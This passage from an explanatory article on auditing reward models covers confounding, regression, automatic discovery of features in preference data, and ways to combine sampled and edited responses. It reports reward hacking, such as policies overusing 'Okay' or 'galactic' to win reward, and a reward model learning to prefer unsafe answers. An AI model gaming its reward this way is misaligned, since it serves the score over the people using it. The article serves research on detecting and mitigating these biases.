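The plain comparison suggests that lists add 1.7 points. Comparing only responses of similar length reduces the estimate to 0.5. Most of the original difference arose because responses with lists were usually longer.

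With many prompts and attributes, exact matches become scarce, and the auditor can fit a regression instead:

$$r(x,y)=a_x+b\cdot\text{list}(y)+c\cdot\text{length}(y)+\text{error}$$

Here *b* is the estimated effect of a list. Each prompt needs its own constant *a*<sub>x</sub>, because scores for different prompts have no common zero. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, uses a similar constant for each conversation. In the example, the regression gives 0.5 for a list and 1.0 for every extra 100 words.

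Lists may still not account for the full 0.5-point difference. Suppose that, at each length, 80% of responses with lists are correct and 50% of those without, and that the reward model gives one point for correctness. Correctness then explains 0.3 of the 0.5 points, and lists add only 0.2. An auditor who hasn't checked whether the responses are correct can't learn this from the table.

Measuring the other attribute helps only if the measurement is accurate. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates responses in which a hidden factor raises both length and quality, but length has no effect on preference. A regression that includes a noisy measure of quality still gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length helps predict the part of quality that the noisy measure misses.

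Auditors can also adjust for too much. If writing a list makes a response longer, matching responses on length removes part of the list's total effect. An auditor predicting the scores responses will get in use needs the unadjusted estimate of 1.7, while one deciding whether the reward model overvalues lists needs something closer to 0.2.

*The Language of Approval* (2025), which studies why online posts earn approval, adjusts for the author's history, the timing and the community. It describes its estimates as causal only if the remaining differences in language are as good as random, which is the assumption behind such adjustments.

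An auditor who can run the policy can make part of this assumption true. At some point in a response, the policy might either begin a list or continue in prose, depending on a random draw. The auditor can stop there and sample several continuations of each kind. Earlier text can't explain a difference in score because it is identical in every sample. The continuations can still differ in length and accuracy, so the comparison measures the total effect of starting a list, including how it changes what the policy writes next.

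### Finding attributes in preference data

These comparisons require the auditor to choose an attribute first. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find attributes automatically in existing pairs of responses. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert both responses to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that describes each difference using a few of 32 learned features, about four on average.
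2. Have a language model describe each feature in words after reading five pairs where it is strong. Keep the description only if it helps predict the feature's value in other pairs.
3. Use regression to estimate how each feature relates to people's choices, after adjusting for the difference in length.

Across seven preference datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, the features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. This is impressive for so few features, but it also means that they miss much of what the reward model uses.

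Some of the preferences were alarming. In LMArena, where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other response was unsafe. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, so the result probably doesn't show that people dislike the topic. A reward model trained on these data might still learn to penalise it where it is relevant.

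Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not cause people's choices, but point out that a model can still learn from a correlation. They tested this for refusals by reversing the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, then training a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no loss of overall performance. This is strong evidence that those pairs had taught the original reward model to prefer unsafe answers.

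The method describes people's preferences, but an auditor could also apply it to the reward model's choices on the same pairs. Comparing the two sets of estimates on pairs that the reward model didn't see in training would show where its preferences differ from people's on natural responses, filling the gap in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) calculates similar length-adjusted effects for language models acting as judges.

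This kind of analysis cannot measure an attribute that never differs within a pair. The responses in PRISM, a dataset sampled from 21 language models, differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Responses differ more in topic in Community Alignment, which was built by asking a single model for four responses with diverse values. An auditor might find no bias about a topic in PRISM only because both responses in each pair treat it the same way.

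### Realism against isolation

| Test responses | Realism | Isolation of one attribute | Rare behaviour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | Varies with the edit and the policy | Good if side effects are small or cancel | Good for any attribute the auditor can name | One or two rewrites per response |
| REFORM's search | Mixed; published examples contain misspellings | Poor, because the whole response can change | Good, including failures that nobody has named | Five scores for every token written |
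| The policy's own responses | Exact for the current policy | Only as good as the adjustments | Poor | Many samples, plus labels for each attribute |
| Existing preference data | Natural, but possibly unlike the policy's responses | Only as good as the adjustments | Poor | Low if the data already exist |

The overlap problem makes it hard to isolate a cause using natural responses. Suppose the policy writes 50 long responses and 49 contain lists. If scores at that length have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated effect of a list has a standard error of about 1.0, because the estimate depends on the single response without a list. An even split would reduce the standard error to 0.28.

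The auditor could instead remove the lists from all 49 responses. If the resulting differences in score also had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be only 0.14. But the estimate would depend on 49 long responses without lists, a kind the policy writes 2% of the time.

REFORM is a poor way to estimate an attribute's effect because it gives up some realism without isolating the attribute. It is more useful for finding problems that would not appear in a list of attributes or a modest sample.

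### Combining samples and edits

Sampling and editing have different weaknesses, so an auditor could combine them:

1. Sample responses from the policy to realistic prompts, and look for attributes that are more common in the high-scoring responses to each prompt.
2. Add and remove each attribute by editing, with more than one rewriter, to test whether it changes the score.
3. Sample new responses to new prompts, and check without any editing whether the reward model favours those with the attribute.

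Wang and colleagues found that adding an unsourced official quotation raised the score, and that 1.6% of sampled responses already contained one. As a final check for best-of-N, an auditor could draw 64 new drafts for each of 1,000 similar prompts and keep the draft the reward model scores highest for each prompt. If quotations were unrelated to the score, about 16 of the 1,000 winners would contain one, give or take four. If 50 did, the reward model would clearly be favouring quotations or something that accompanies them. The auditor would have to generate and score 64,000 drafts, but label only the winners and a random sample of the rest.

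If edits that add an attribute raise the score but the highest-scoring drafts don't contain it more often than the others, the effect may be too small to matter among real drafts, or the rewriter may express the attribute differently from the policy. If the highest-scoring drafts do contain it more often but the edits don't change the score, another attribute is probably responsible, unless the edits were poor.

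For reinforcement learning, the new responses should come from a policy in training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling chatbot with a reward model, and the share of its replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A story-writing policy came to use the word "galactic" in nearly every story. An audit of the starting policy's responses could easily have missed both patterns.

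Baldo and colleagues' own method looks for such patterns during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can propose a penalty for a behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. Another model then subtracts half a point from the score of each response that shows the behaviour. With the penalties, the counselling chatbot scored 3.80 on an outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 without them, and the story-writing policy scored 60.5, compared with 54.8. This is good evidence that the patterns were worth penalising, but not that the reward model favoured "Okay" itself, because the researchers used natural responses without adding or removing the word.

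Researchers have tried each part of the combined design, but apparently not all three together. Wang and colleagues found patterns in samples and tested them with edits, but their final check on new prompts used edits again. Fein and colleagues learned corrections from edits and tested them on unedited best-of-N drafts, but they started with known biases. Baldo and colleagues followed patterns through training but did not test them with edits. Wang and colleagues' ten confirmed biases now need only the check on fresh, unedited responses. The reward model and the prompts' topics are already public.
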